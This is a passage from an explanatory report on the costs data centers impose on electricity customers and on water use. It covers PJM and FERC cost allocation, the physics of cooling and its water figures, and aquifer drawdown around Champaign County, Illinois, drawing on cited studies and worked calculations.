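The other promise, that the campus would pay for all the electricity it used, adds no protection, because every customer has to do that. The campus's bills would include a share of capacity and transmission costs, but its demand could still raise those costs for other customers. New lines beyond the site would be a separate expense from the substation, and PJM could spread the cost of any large regional lines across several states. If the utility built other equipment for the campus, protecting households from the kind of loss in the example would also require minimum payments and collateral from the campus.

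A letter to the council doesn't set the terms of electric service. To make the promise enforceable, the utility could put the same commitments in its contract with Atmosphere, or regulators could require them in a tariff.

Servistar promised Westfield that it would not harm other customers' service or raise their costs. According to WAMC, it would be an "Independent Customer" of Westfield Gas & Electric, the city's utility, with no direct connection to the local distribution system. The promise about service is plausible because a campus that connects straight to high-voltage lines doesn't wear out or overload the poles, wires and transformers on residential streets. The city also has less equipment that could become stranded.

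The claim about costs is too broad, because Westfield's customers pay for more than the distribution system. Customers across New England share the cost of many high-voltage lines, and a large campus could require new ones. The campus could also raise wholesale electricity prices, or it could lower other customers' costs by paying a share of the existing regional lines. Knowing how Servistar would connect to the grid isn't enough to tell whether other customers' costs would rise or fall overall.

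### State rules and the federal orders

Maryland's protections were unfinished when its counties paused data centers. David Lapp, who heads the Office of People's Counsel, told Inside Climate News in July that the state's Public Service Commission was drafting rules on data centers' distribution costs. Federal regulators had authority over transmission, capacity and energy costs. Starting in January 2027, a state registry will list data centers' energy and water use, and it may reveal which developers have requested power for the same project in several places.

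Maryland Governor Wes Moore signed an executive order on September 23 that creates a framework for data center development. He plans to work with legislators to repeal the state's sales tax exemption for data centers (Ramirez, 2026, *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development*). Repealing the exemption would raise tax revenue but would not change how utilities divide their costs.

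A broader bill in Illinois, the POWER Act, would have made data centers pay the full cost of their energy use, so that utilities could not pass it on to households and local businesses, but it failed to advance in the legislature on June 1. CU-CitizenAccess' *Champaign County seeking legal counsel to regulate data centers* (2026) reports that officials in Champaign County, in central Illinois, were already drafting their own rules. Emily Rodriguez, who chairs the county's data center task force, said the county would have a hard time making data centers pay for their own energy and infrastructure, "but the state absolutely can".

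Federal regulators are addressing the risk that demand will not arrive, but not the formula that Maryland is challenging. On June 18, FERC ordered six grid operators to justify their rules for connecting large customers or propose better ones. Climate Solutions Law (2026) lists ISO New England and MISO among the six, so the orders also matter to Westfield and central Illinois.

FERC's preliminary view is that large customers in PJM need "cost recovery agreements". The company that buys transmission for a data center, often a utility, would provide financial security and guarantee a minimum payment even if the data center used less power than planned or never opened. These agreements resemble Ohio's tariff but would protect a wider group. Several utilities and state regulators told FERC that a data center's payments under a state tariff may help its own utility's customers without reducing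 what neighboring utilities pay for shared lines.

FERC said it did not intend to change how grid operators divide the cost of upgrades across a region. In July, ratepayer advocates from five states objected that this left consumers exposed (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). A guarantee that a Virginia data center will pay its minimum bill protects Maryland households only from costs that would otherwise become stranded. Maryland could still owe its usual share of a line that the data center uses fully.

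The June orders did not change any tariff by themselves, the law firm Foley & Lardner explains in *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. FERC gave PJM 60 days to respond but later extended the grid operators' deadlines to mid-November, Utility Dive reported. Major grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review, Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. The combined review could show where a new plant would reduce the need for new lines. FERC must approve the proposals before they can take effect.

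### Making data centers bring their own power

Minimum payments for power lines cannot solve PJM's shortage of generating capacity. The market monitor wants data centers to sign contracts for their own power plants. PJM would hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for data centers that can't, Utility Dive reports. Other customers would no longer pay a higher capacity price because of data centers, or buy capacity for data centers that might never open.

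Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House in March 2026 to protect households from such costs. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, said they could not keep that promise under PJM's current rules and that a separate auction was the only way to keep it.

The idea works only if the power plants are new. A data center that contracts with an existing plant takes that supply away from everyone else, so the shortage remains. New plants take years to build, and a gas plant next to a data center adds air pollution. The POWER Act's sponsors wanted "new clean capacity and energy", which did not have to be on the same site as the data center. In Champaign County, Planning and Zoning Director John Hall said people at a Farm Bureau meeting worried that this would put more solar panels on the best farmland.

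Legal limits on PJM's authority have slowed these proposals so far. The monitor filed a complaint to establish that PJM could refuse large customers it cannot serve, but FERC denied it, according to RTO Insider. PJM then proposed its own "bring your own new capacity" rules, which would let it cut power to large customers that lack matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9, 2026. It said the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

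State legislatures may therefore have to write some of these requirements themselves, which Illinois has already tried and failed to do once. State rules would work best if several PJM states adopted them together, because those states share the same power supply.

PJM also planned a one-time "backstop" purchase of about 6,800 MW to cover the shortage from its last main auction. The purchase could have brought in new power plants with longer contracts, but customers would have taken on the risk that the demand would not appear. Lapp's office warned that the plan could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*).

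FERC approved only part of the plan in September because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM delayed the purchase (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). In October, the US Department of Energy suggested that PJM continuously track which projects open, shrink or get canceled, so it can charge the cost of new plants to the customers responsible (Howland 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

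By November, utilities had sharply lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers. PJM might therefore need to buy as little as 630 MW, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). If PJM had kept to its original schedule and bought the full 6,800 MW, customers could have been committed to paying for more than ten times as much capacity as PJM needed under the new forecasts.

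## How cooling uses water, and how much

A data center's water use depends largely on how it gets rid of heat. A site that relies entirely on evaporation can need more than a million gallons a day for every 100 MW. A site with dry coolers uses almost no water on site, but it usually draws more electricity, and power plants may use water to produce it. Some water figures measure withdrawal, which is all the water a site takes in, while others measure consumption, which is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates.

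### From the chip to the outdoor air

Large data centers typically remove heat through three loops, according to *Estimating data center water use*, a research review (Masanet, 2026). The first loop carries heat away from the servers, using either fans that blow cool air through the racks or pumps that push liquid through cold plates attached to the chips. A heat exchanger passes the heat to a second loop, usually of chilled water, without mixing the two fluids. A chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, cools the second loop and moves its heat into a third. The third loop releases the heat outdoors and accounts for most of the water loss.

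At many conventional data centers, the third loop runs through an open cooling tower. Warm water sprays down through the tower while outdoor air flows up. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it, and the rest returns to the chiller at a lower temperature. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator regularly drains and replaces some of the water. The drained water, called blowdown, counts as withdrawal but not as consumption if it goes back to the local water system.

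A dry cooler works much like a car radiator. Fans blow outdoor air over sealed pipes, and no water evaporates, though the fans can add to a site's noise. A dry cooler cannot bring the liquid below the temperature of the outdoor air, so it works best with equipment that tolerates warm coolant. Masanet calculates that if servers can accept liquid at 45°C (113°F), a dry cooler can serve them without a chiller until the outdoor air reaches about 40°C (104°F). New AI racks may accept liquid that warm, but *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that air still cools about 20% or more of the load in liquid-cooled AI racks, and air-cooled equipment generally needs lower temperatures.

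Hybrid systems combine the two methods. Some run dry in mild weather and spray water into the incoming air on hot days. Others bring in filtered outdoor air when conditions allow and otherwise use chillers and towers. A hybrid site can use little water over a year and still need a lot on a hot afternoon.

### What "closed loop" promises

The term "closed loop" often describes only the liquid that recirculates past the servers, so a site with a closed loop indoors may still have an open tower outside. Even a closed outdoor loop can consume water, because some towers spray water over the outside of the sealed pipes.

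Suzanne Paquette told the Westfield council that closed-loop systems use much more water than companies disclose, The Reminder reported. The loop itself uses little water. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop in a data center that has 100 MW of servers takes roughly 120,000 to 400,000 gallons, about what three to eight homes use indoors in a year. Operators flush and refill it only occasionally. None of the 31 studies in Masanet's review counted this water, but the amount is too small to change their estimates much.

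Paquette's claim is more plausible for a whole site. Han and colleagues describe a data center under construction in Indiana whose owner advertises a "closed-loop, liquid-cooled system that recirculates the same water". The site has still secured capacity for 8 million gallons of water a day for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather.

Outsiders often cannot check how much water a company uses. Seven of the top 20 data center operators do not publish their water use per unit of electricity, according to Koomey's *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which Amazon Web Services funded. The Dalles, Oregon, sued to keep Google's water figures from a newspaper, and Google paid for the lawsuit, according to Fortune (2026). In Fayette County, Georgia, a data center used nearly 30 million gallons of water without paying, and nobody noticed for months, Ars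 Technica reported in *Data center guzzled 30 million gallons of water* (2026).

This evidence doesn't show that closed-loop sites in particular use more water than their operators report. A council can learn more by asking how the heat will leave the building and how much water the site will withdraw on its hottest day.

### How much water evaporation takes

Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.45 megajoules of heat. A 100 MW site at full power produces 100 megajoules of heat every second. If evaporation removed all of it, the site would lose:

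100 ÷ 2.45 = 40.8 kilograms of water per second

Over a day, that comes to 3.5 million kilograms, or about 930,000 gallons.

Blowdown increases the amount of water the site must withdraw. If the operator lets minerals build up to four times their level in the incoming water (four cycles of concentration), a quarter of that water leaves as blowdown and the rest evaporates. The site then needs 930,000 × 4/3, or about 1.24 million gallons a day. At two cycles, it would need 1.86 million.

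The industry usually reports water use in liters per kilowatt-hour of server electricity, a measure called water usage effectiveness. The table compares the calculation with three published figures. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief from the Pacific Institute, a water research group, gives the US average and the AI estimate. The Amazon figure comes from the company's first disclosure of its data centers' water use, according to TechYes' *Amazon data centers water use* (2026).

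| | Liters per kilowatt-hour | Gallons a day at a steady 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporation removes all the heat | 1.47 | 930,000 |
| The same, with blowdown at four cycles | 1.96 | 1.24 million |
| Modeled US average, 2023 | 0.36 | 228,000 |
| Estimate for AI data centers | 1.8 | 1.14 million |
| Amazon worldwide, 2025 | 0.12 | 76,000 |

The average US data center consumes about a quarter of the water that cooling entirely by evaporation would take. In cool months, outdoor air can provide much of the cooling. Many sites use dry or hybrid systems, and even a cooling tower sheds some heat by warming the air that passes through it. Sites also rarely run at their full rating, which further reduces their daily water use. Among 12 companies that Han and colleagues compared, averages for 2024 ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 liters of water per kilowatt-hour.

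Cooley and Shimabuku attribute the high AI figure to the denser heat of AI servers. But a kilowatt-hour produces the same amount of heat in any chip, so the difference must come from the cooling equipment and operating temperatures that the estimate assumes. According to Masanet, the study behind the estimate also includes a 2030 scenario in which advanced liquid cooling reduces the US average to 0.22. AI data centers do not have to use more water per kilowatt-hour than other data centers, but even an efficient one can use a lot of water because of its size.

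### The 5 million gallons a day, and what sites report

Many articles say that a large data center can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day. Shah compares this to the needs of a city of 50,000 people and links to the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, a Washington nonprofit. More than 120 groups repeated the figure in a letter to Congress, according to The Blackshear Times.

Cooley and Shimabuku collected figures for 65 large data centers for 2024 or 2025, mainly from Google and Microsoft. None of the sites withdrew that much on average. The largest user averaged 3.9 million gallons a day, and the median site averaged 121,000, about one-fortieth of the widely cited figure.

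Five million gallons a day is misleading as a figure for ordinary use but more realistic as a peak. It is roughly what a 400 MW site would need if it ran at full power and evaporation removed all its heat. The three biggest users in the sample averaged 3.1 million gallons a day, and a data center's water use on its peak days can be 3 to 30 times its average. Those three sites probably passed 5 million gallons on some hot days.

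Google's figures for individual sites show the upper part of the range. TapWaterData, a website on local water supplies, lists 434.4 million gallons of water for The Dalles in 2024 and about 1 billion for Council Bluffs, Iowa.

| Site or building | Gallons a day | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana site with closed-loop server cooling | 8 million | Reserved capacity |
| Google, Council Bluffs | 2.7 million | Average, 2024 |
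| Google, The Dalles | 1.2 million | Average, 2024 |
| Median of 65 large data centers | 121,000 | Average, 2024 or 2025 |
| Large hospital | 74,000 | Average, 2012 survey |
| Dickerson, Maryland | 69,300 | Planned maximum |
| Large office building | 18,000 | Average, 2012 survey |

Industry groups have told California lawmakers that most data centers use no more water than a large office building, citing a 2024 study from Virginia. In Cooley and Shimabuku's sample, 91% of the sites used more than that. Both findings can be true, because the sample covers very large companies' sites and most data centers are smaller. Some of the sites in the sample may be whole campuses.

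The Dickerson campus would take up to 69,300 gallons a day from the Potomac River, according to MoCo Monitor's *Council Hearing Set on Two-Year Data Center Permit Moratorium* (2026). That is about as much as 500 homes use indoors. If the campus draws 360 MW, as Cheryl Gannon told the council, cooling it entirely by evaporation would take about 4.5 million gallons a day. The planned maximum is less than 2% of that, so the campus would have to release nearly all its heat without evaporating water.

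Dickerson is a modest water user for its size if the figure is a daily maximum. If it is an annual average, withdrawals could be many times higher in hot weather. Gannon is right to ask about the hottest and driest weeks, and a permit that limits daily withdrawals would set a legal cap on water use in those weeks.

### Saving water by using more electricity

Evaporation can cool water below the outdoor air temperature, so chillers do less work. Without it, a site often needs more electricity. *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026) models this tradeoff for a data center in southeast Michigan with 200 MW of servers. The hybrid design in the table cools with outdoor air when the weather is cool and dry enough, and with a water-cooled chiller the rest of the time. Water figures are in millions of gallons a day.

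| Cooling | Average electricity use | Water on site | Water at power plants | Total water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled chiller | 352 MW | 4.67 | 3.24 | 7.91 |
| Hybrid | 315 MW | 2.32 | 2.88 | 5.20 |
| Air-cooled chiller | 463 MW | 0.15 | 4.28 | 4.43 |

In this model, moving from water to air cooling cut water use on site by 97% but raised electricity use by 32%. Power plants used more water as a result, but total water consumption still fell by 44%. Much of the remaining water comes from other rivers and lakes. The hybrid system used the least electricity, even though local humidity limited cooling with outdoor air to a quarter of days.

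These estimates are worst cases, because Alston and colleagues chose the least efficient values in the published range for the two chillers. Removing all the heat from 352 MW by evaporation would take about 3.3 million gallons of water a day. The 4.67 million figure probably also includes blowdown, which a real site would send to a treatment plant.

Cooling without evaporation uses more electricity, but the difference is usually smaller over a whole year than in hot weather. Han and colleagues cite company disclosures that water cooling uses 25% to 35% less electricity than air cooling, especially in summer. But at two Nevada sites with the same owner, the one that cooled mainly without evaporation used about 6% to 10% more electricity over the year for the same computing. The summer difference matters for household bills because capacity costs depend on peak demand. A town that requires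 dry cooling protects its own water supply but may add to that peak.

The amount of water used to generate the extra electricity depends on the type of power plant. Alston and colleagues use 26 gallons per megawatt-hour for solar panels and zero for wind, and cite a median of 687 for coal plants that make steam. A 100 MW data center running entirely on power from these coal plants would consume about 1.65 million gallons a day at the power plant, more than full evaporative cooling consumes on site. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) likewise finds that the choice of cooling matters most when the power comes from wind or solar, and that the power source matters more when power plants use a lot of water.

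Most power plants do not use drinking water, but three-quarters of the water that Cooley and Shimabuku traced to data centers was drinkable. Saving water at a distant coal plant therefore does not help a town with limited treatment capacity supply more drinking water.

### National totals

The most widely used national estimate, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is that data centers directly consumed 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023 and that the power plants supplying them consumed another 211 billion. The total was less than 1% of US water consumption, according to *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank.

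The laboratory's updated *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centers' electricity use will more than triple from 2024 to 2030, to 649 million megawatt-hours. Their water use may grow more slowly, because newer sites may evaporate less. Han and colleagues project that data centers will consume 60 to 110 billion gallons a year on site by 2030 if water use per kilowatt-hour stays at its 2024 level. That would be 4% to 7% of all the water consumed from US public water systems. Data centers could consume half as much if the industry becomes much more efficient.

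Other forecasts differ far more. Masanet's totals for 2030, which include water used at power plants, differ by a factor of 24 depending on whether he combines the highest or the lowest assumptions he found in US studies. One reason is that analysts disagree about how much of the evaporation from reservoirs to attribute to hydropower. Depending on the method, estimates range from about 4 to 84 liters per kilowatt-hour of US hydropower. A reported "water footprint" for data centers therefore means little without an explanation of how the estimate counts reservoir evaporation.

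### Whether the water problem is overstated

Data centers account for a small share of national water use. In a blog post, *The AI water issue is fake*, Masley calculates that they directly consumed about 0.04% of the fresh water consumed in the United States in 2023. That was about 3% of what golf courses consumed. Masley expects direct use to triple by 2030, to about 150 million gallons a day, enough to irrigate 260 square miles of corn, or 1% of the country's irrigated corn. Han and colleagues project up to 300 million gallons a day, which is about 0.2% of current national consumption.

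Data centers also use less water than golf courses in some dry places. Golf courses in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, use 29 billion gallons a year. All of Arizona's data centers were expected to use 905 million gallons in 2025, according to an estimate Masley cites. The Blackshear Times reports a forecast by Ceres, an advocacy group, that direct cooling in the Phoenix area will use 3.7 billion gallons a year once every planned data center is running. That would be a tenfold increase, but still only about an eighth of what the county's golf courses use. Masley adds that data centers there generate about 50 times as much tax revenue per gallon as golf courses.

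ITIF (2026) suggests that water has become "a convenient hook" for people who oppose data centers, or AI, for other reasons. That may be true of some opponents, but their motives don't affect whether a particular town has enough water.

National shares are little help with that question either, because a town depends on its own sources, pipes and treatment plant. Google's data centers used roughly a quarter of all the water used in The Dalles in 2021, according to Fortune. Data centers also return less of their water than most customers do. A typical site in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample consumed 74% of what it withdrew, compared with about 12% for public water supplies as a whole. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) examined 4,147 US data center locations and found that nearly 75% faced water stress in at least one month and 12% faced it all year.

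Masley accepts that individual data centers, like other large industrial sites, can strain local systems and need careful planning. He therefore disagrees with Han and colleagues less than his title suggests. They also describe the annual totals as relatively modest, but argue that the main problem is demand on the hottest days, which yearly figures don't show.

Suppose a 100 MW hybrid site uses dry cooling for most of the year and relies fully on evaporative cooling for 20 hot days, at 1.24 million gallons a day. Over the year it averages 68,000 gallons a day, less than a large hospital. On those 20 days it needs 18 times its average, probably when residents are watering their gardens, and the utility must have enough pipe and treatment capacity ready all year to meet that peak. A hospital's highest daily water use, by contrast, is usually only one and a half to two times its average.

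Han and colleagues estimate that 100 MW of servers with evaporative cooling generally need 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day of peak water capacity, and possibly more than 5 million in hot climates. The upper figures are well above the 1.24 million in the calculation, so they probably include more blowdown, water that cools hot incoming air, or a safety margin. Han and colleagues also project that data centers nationwide will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new peak capacity from 2024 to 2030 if water use per kilowatt-hour does not improve, or 227 to 604 million if it falls by 10% a year. New York City's water supply averages about 1,000 million gallons a day. Water is harder to move over long distances than electricity, so spare capacity in New York cannot help a small town in Georgia on a hot day.

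## What heavy pumping does to aquifers and town water systems

A data center that pumps groundwater lowers the water level around its well, which can leave a neighbor's well dry even when the aquifer as a whole is nearly full. A data center that buys water from a town can push demand past what the treatment plant and pipes can deliver on a hot day, even if the town has enough water over the year. In Champaign County, Illinois, where residents feared for the Mahomet Aquifer, state scientists expect existing users to have enough water through 2050 but warn that new high-capacity wells could harm private wells.

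### How a neighbor's well can fail while the aquifer is healthy

Rain and leaking streams refill the sand, gravel or rock of an aquifer, which is called recharge, and water leaves through rivers, springs and wells. How fast an aquifer recharges depends largely on what lies on top of it. Roadcap, Knapp and colleagues (2011) report in *Meeting East-Central Illinois Water Needs to 2050* that in Mason County, where the sand of the Mahomet Aquifer reaches the surface, about 11 of the 39 inches of yearly precipitation become recharge. Farther east, thick glacial clay covers the aquifer, and in earlier models less than an inch of water a year flowed through the clay.

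The clay also keeps the water under pressure, so the water in a well rises above the top of the sand. Hydrologists call such an aquifer confined. When the water level in a confined aquifer drops, the pressure falls but the sand stays full, so the aquifer releases very little water. In the confined part near Champaign, a one-foot drop over a square mile releases only about 65,000 gallons, compared with as much as 40 million gallons where the aquifer is unconfined.

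A pump lowers the water level most at the well and less with distance, so the lowered surface is shaped like a funnel, called a "cone of depression". The cone spreads until it draws in enough extra recharge or stream water to balance the pumping. It spreads quickly in a confined aquifer because each foot of decline yields little water.

Suppose a household's pump hangs 10 feet below the water level in its well, and pumping from a new well nearby lowers that level by 12 feet. The household's pump will suck air even if there is 100 feet of wet sand beneath it. The owner can lower the pump or, if the well is too shallow, drill a deeper well.

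In *Hydrogeology and Ground-Water Availability in Southwest McLean and Southeast Tazewell Counties*, Wilson, Roadcap and colleagues (1998) modeled part of the Mahomet Aquifer and found that a new municipal well field could affect as many as 400 private wells. They also found that the aquifer could sustain more than 37.5 million gallons a day from several well fields if they were far enough apart.

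### The drop from pumping 1 million gallons a day

The hydrologist Charles Theis published the standard formula for drawdown, the fall in water level that pumping causes, in 1935:

s = Q ÷ (4πT) × W(u), where u = r²S ÷ (4Tt)

- s is the drawdown, in feet.
- Q is the pumping rate.
- T is the transmissivity, which measures how easily water flows through the full thickness of the aquifer.
- S is the storage coefficient, the volume of water that each square foot of aquifer releases when the level drops by a foot.
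- r is the distance from the pumped well, and t is the time since pumping began.
- W(u) is the "well function". When u is small, it is close to −0.577 − ln(u).

Visocky and Schicht (1969), in *Groundwater Resources of the Buried Mahomet Bedrock Valley*, analyzed a pumping test about 3.5 miles west of Champaign. They calculated a transmissivity of 252,000 gallons a day per foot, or about 33,700 square feet a day, and a storage coefficient of 0.00031. If a new well there pumps 1 million gallons a day for a year, the drawdown one mile (5,280 feet) away is:

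u = 5,280² × 0.00031 ÷ (4 × 33,700 × 365) = 0.000176

W(u) = −0.577 + 8.645 = 8.07

s = 1,000,000 ÷ (4π × 252,000) × 8.07 = 2.5 feet

Drawdown is proportional to the pumping rate. The Indiana data center with closed-loop server cooling reserved a capacity of 8 million gallons a day for its hottest days, and the last column of the table uses that rate. That column is an upper limit because no site would pump at its peak rate all year.

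| Distance from the well | Drawdown after a year at 1 million gallons a day | At 8 million gallons a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | 5.1 feet | 40 feet |
| 1,000 feet | 3.6 feet | 29 feet |
| 1 mile | 2.5 feet | 20 feet |
| 5 miles | 1.5 feet | 12 feet |

The result for one mile is close to what Roadcap and colleagues found at Champaign. The water level in an observation well about a mile from several of the water company's wells fell by roughly 3 feet for every additional million gallons pumped per day.

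The close match is partly luck. Theis assumed a uniform aquifer that extends forever and receives no recharge. The real aquifer fills a buried valley. The valley wall blocks water from one side, which increases the drawdown, while leakage from above reduces it. Visocky and Schicht used a version of the formula that includes leakage, and with their test values it gives a drawdown of only about 4 inches at one mile. But it assumes that the water level in the shallower aquifer supplying the leakage stays constant, and around Champaign that level has fallen too. The long record from the observation well is therefore a better guide than either formula.

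A 100 MW data center cooled entirely by evaporation would need about 1.24 million gallons of water a day. By these figures, pumping that much would lower the water level in wells a mile away by 3 or 4 feet, which is enough to matter for a household whose pump has little water above it. The pumping would not come close to draining the aquifer, because the water level around Champaign is 50 to 100 feet above the top of the sand.

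### Champaign County and the Mahomet Aquifer

About 800,000 people in central Illinois get their drinking water from the Mahomet Aquifer. On April 23, 2026, the Champaign County Board paused new data centers with at least 10,000 square feet of processing area for 12 months. More than a hundred residents attended in support, according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County Board approves 1-year data center moratorium* (2026). Samuel Tomory, a sixth grader, told the board that the county needed the aquifer's water but did not need AI. Alice Smith, an Urbana farmer, had warned about water depletion in February, when the board set up its data center task force, according to IPM Newsroom's *A new task force in Champaign County will set parameters* (2026).

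No developer had filed a proposal, though officials knew of interest from a company they would not name. Board member Stephanie Fortado pointed out that a neighboring county could allow a data center just across the border, which could still affect Champaign's water, according to Bottar in *As people protest data centers across the Heartland*.

The Illinois State Water Survey, a research body at the University of Illinois, has studied the aquifer for decades. It does not consider any current user "at risk" of a shortage through 2050 under the demand it has modeled. But its paper *East Central Illinois* adds that more high-capacity wells could have "unacceptable impacts" on private wells or small streams. The paper reports a 100-foot cone of depression at Champaign-Urbana.

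Roadcap and colleagues estimated that the aquifer as a whole could supply 2.7 times the demand they projected for 2050, but the spare water is spread unevenly. Near the Illinois River, where the sand reaches the surface, wells could pump many times more without a significant regional effect. Around Champaign, a new well field pumping more than 20 million gallons a day could cause large drops in water levels and affect many private wells.

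Even without such a well field, they expected the water level at the observation well to fall another 8 to 31 feet by 2050. The water would still be at least 55 feet above the top of the sand, but some private well owners might have to lower their pumps. Several vulnerable wells near the water company's newest well field had already been replaced as a precaution. The projections accounted for new ethanol plants but were made before the AI boom.

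Pumping also takes water from rivers. In the Survey's model, wells around Champaign pump 38.6 million gallons a day more in 2050 than in 1930. About half of the extra water comes from faster recharge, and about a third would otherwise have flowed into rivers.

Some descriptions of the aquifer are too bleak. It is sand and gravel in a valley cut into the bedrock, not the deep bedrock aquifer that Inside Climate News' *As Data Centers Proliferate Across Illinois, Communities Grapple* says can take centuries to recharge. Clay does slow its recharge, but a water supply depends more on how much water arrives each year than on how long an empty aquifer would take to refill. Ana Barros, an engineer at the University of Illinois, said in IPM Newsroom's *What happens if new data centers come to C-U* that the aquifer is small and isolated and "may not be renewable". She is right that it depends on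 local rain, but Roadcap and colleagues estimated recharge around Champaign at 87 million gallons a day in 2005, when wells there took 32 million and rivers received most of the rest.

### What the county's task force heard in June

At the task force's June 1 meeting on water, Rick Manner, who runs the local sanitary district, gave the most reassuring estimate. Manner (2026), in *Data Center Task Force Meeting*, considered one to four small or mid-sized data centers using 300,000 to 1 million gallons a day. He estimated that the county would still use less of the aquifer's water than it did in the 1990s, because homes, businesses and the water company have become more efficient.

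That conclusion depends on the size of the data centers. Another of Manner's slides gives a higher estimate for a single mid-sized center with cooling towers, 0.3 to 0.9 billion gallons a year. Four centers at the top of that range would use 3.6 billion gallons a year, more than the drop of about 2 billion gallons in yearly flow at one of the district's two treatment plants over the past decade. Flow at the other plant has risen. Sewage flow is also an imperfect measure of pumping because it varies with rainfall, and 2025 was very dry.

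Manner listed very large data centers, or several mid-sized ones, as an improbable but possible threat to the aquifer, along with widespread irrigation. If 5% of the county's farms applied 12 inches of water a year, they would pump about as much as the sanitary district's 150,000 residents use.

Manner preferred cooling towers to chillers because towers need less electricity. Manner suggested running the towers on treated wastewater, which would cut their use of new water by 80%. Chillers would cut it by more than 99%. CU-CitizenAccess reported that task force members were considering requiring closed-loop cooling. However, Johanna Smith of the Alliance for Water Efficiency told them that a data center often has several cooling loops, according to the minutes of the Champaign County Board's *Data Center Activities Task Force* (2026). A closed-loop rule would therefore have to cover the outdoor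 loop too.

The county would also struggle to enforce strict rules. It lacks home rule, so state law caps its fines at $500, and a court must impose them. Aurora, whose ordinance the task force used as a guide, can fine a data center $1,000 to $5,000 a day for each violation.

### The proposed state ban on using the aquifer

Illinois sets no general limit on groundwater pumping. Robert Hirschfeld of the environmental group Prairie Rivers Network told IPM Newsroom that landowners may make "reasonable use" of the water under their land, and that only another landowner can challenge that use in court. Owners of wells that can pump at least 100,000 gallons a day must report their use each year, but enforcement is lax, according to *Drought causing ongoing concerns, legislative hearings about Illinois water supply* (Hytrek, 2026). State Water Survey scientists told Hytrek that monthly or quarterly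 figures would help them model droughts and peak demand.

State Senator Chapin Rose introduced a much stricter measure, SB 4004, on February 6, 2026. The *Data Center Water Transparency and Aquifer Protection Act* (2026) would forbid data centers to use water from the Mahomet Aquifer. Existing ones would have until January 1, 2028, to stop withdrawing groundwater from it and switch to reclaimed water, surface water, or closed-loop or air-cooled systems. Violators would face a penalty of up to $50,000, plus up to $10,000 for each day the violation continued. The bill would also bar local governments from signing non-disclosure agreements about a data center's water use. The last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's page for *SB4004* (2026) is a February 25 referral to a Senate panel on AI and social media.

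A statewide law would solve Fortado's problem of a data center just over the county line. But the bill has no size threshold and no exception for small uses. Read literally, it would stop a data center from using Mahomet water to fill a closed cooling loop or supply its restrooms. Manner told the task force that a complete ban on using drinking water would be a problem even for a chiller system. The bill also doesn't restrict pumping by other large users, so a limit on withdrawals from any high-capacity well would protect neighbors more directly.

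### Why a town can run short on the hottest day

Most data centers buy their water instead of drilling wells. *Data Centers Water Footprint* (Privette, Barros and Cai, 2026), a paper in the Champaign County Board's June packet, cites an estimate that major operators get more than 97% of their water from municipal systems.

Engineers size treatment plants, pumps, tanks and mains for the day of highest demand, with a reserve for fighting fires. Each part has its own limit, so a town with a full reservoir can still run short if one pumping station or main is too small. Data centers are hard to plan for because their water use on their peak day can be more than 30 times their average, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for most customers.

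*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives an extreme example from Wisconsin, where a Microsoft facility requested 700,000 gallons a day of peak capacity against average use of 23,000. The paper puts the national cost of new water capacity for data centers at $7 billion to $58 billion, or very roughly $10 million to $40 million for each million gallons a day. At those prices, 700,000 gallons a day of capacity would cost $7 million to $28 million. If the utility charged $6 per 1,000 gallons, the facility's average use would bring in about $50,000 a year.

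Other customers would then have to pay for most of the expansion, unless the company paid for it up front or paid a fixed charge for the capacity it reserved. Han and colleagues describe a technology company that pledged up to $400 million to upgrade a public water system for its campus, and another operator that paid for water storage in its host town.

Residents near the Georgia data center that used nearly 30 million gallons without paying reportedly had low water pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Meta data center allegedly muddies Georgia town's drinking water, investigation underway* reports that the data center used the water over 15 months, an average of about 64,000 gallons a day, which is less than a large hospital uses. If the data center did lower the pressure, it probably did so by drawing water in short bursts or through a main that was too small, rather than by using up the area's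 supply.

### Muddy wells near Meta's data center in Georgia

The best-known complaint about well water near a data center is more about construction than cooling. Beverly and Jeff Morris live 1,000 feet from Meta's site in Newton County, Georgia. Tan reports in *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door* that months after construction began in 2018, their dishwasher, washing machine and toilet stopped working, and within a year their water had slowed to a trickle. Jeff Morris traced the problem to sediment.

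The Morrises and three other families have sued Meta. They allege that tree clearing, blasting and excavation disturbed the aquifer and filled their wells with silt, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water* (2026).

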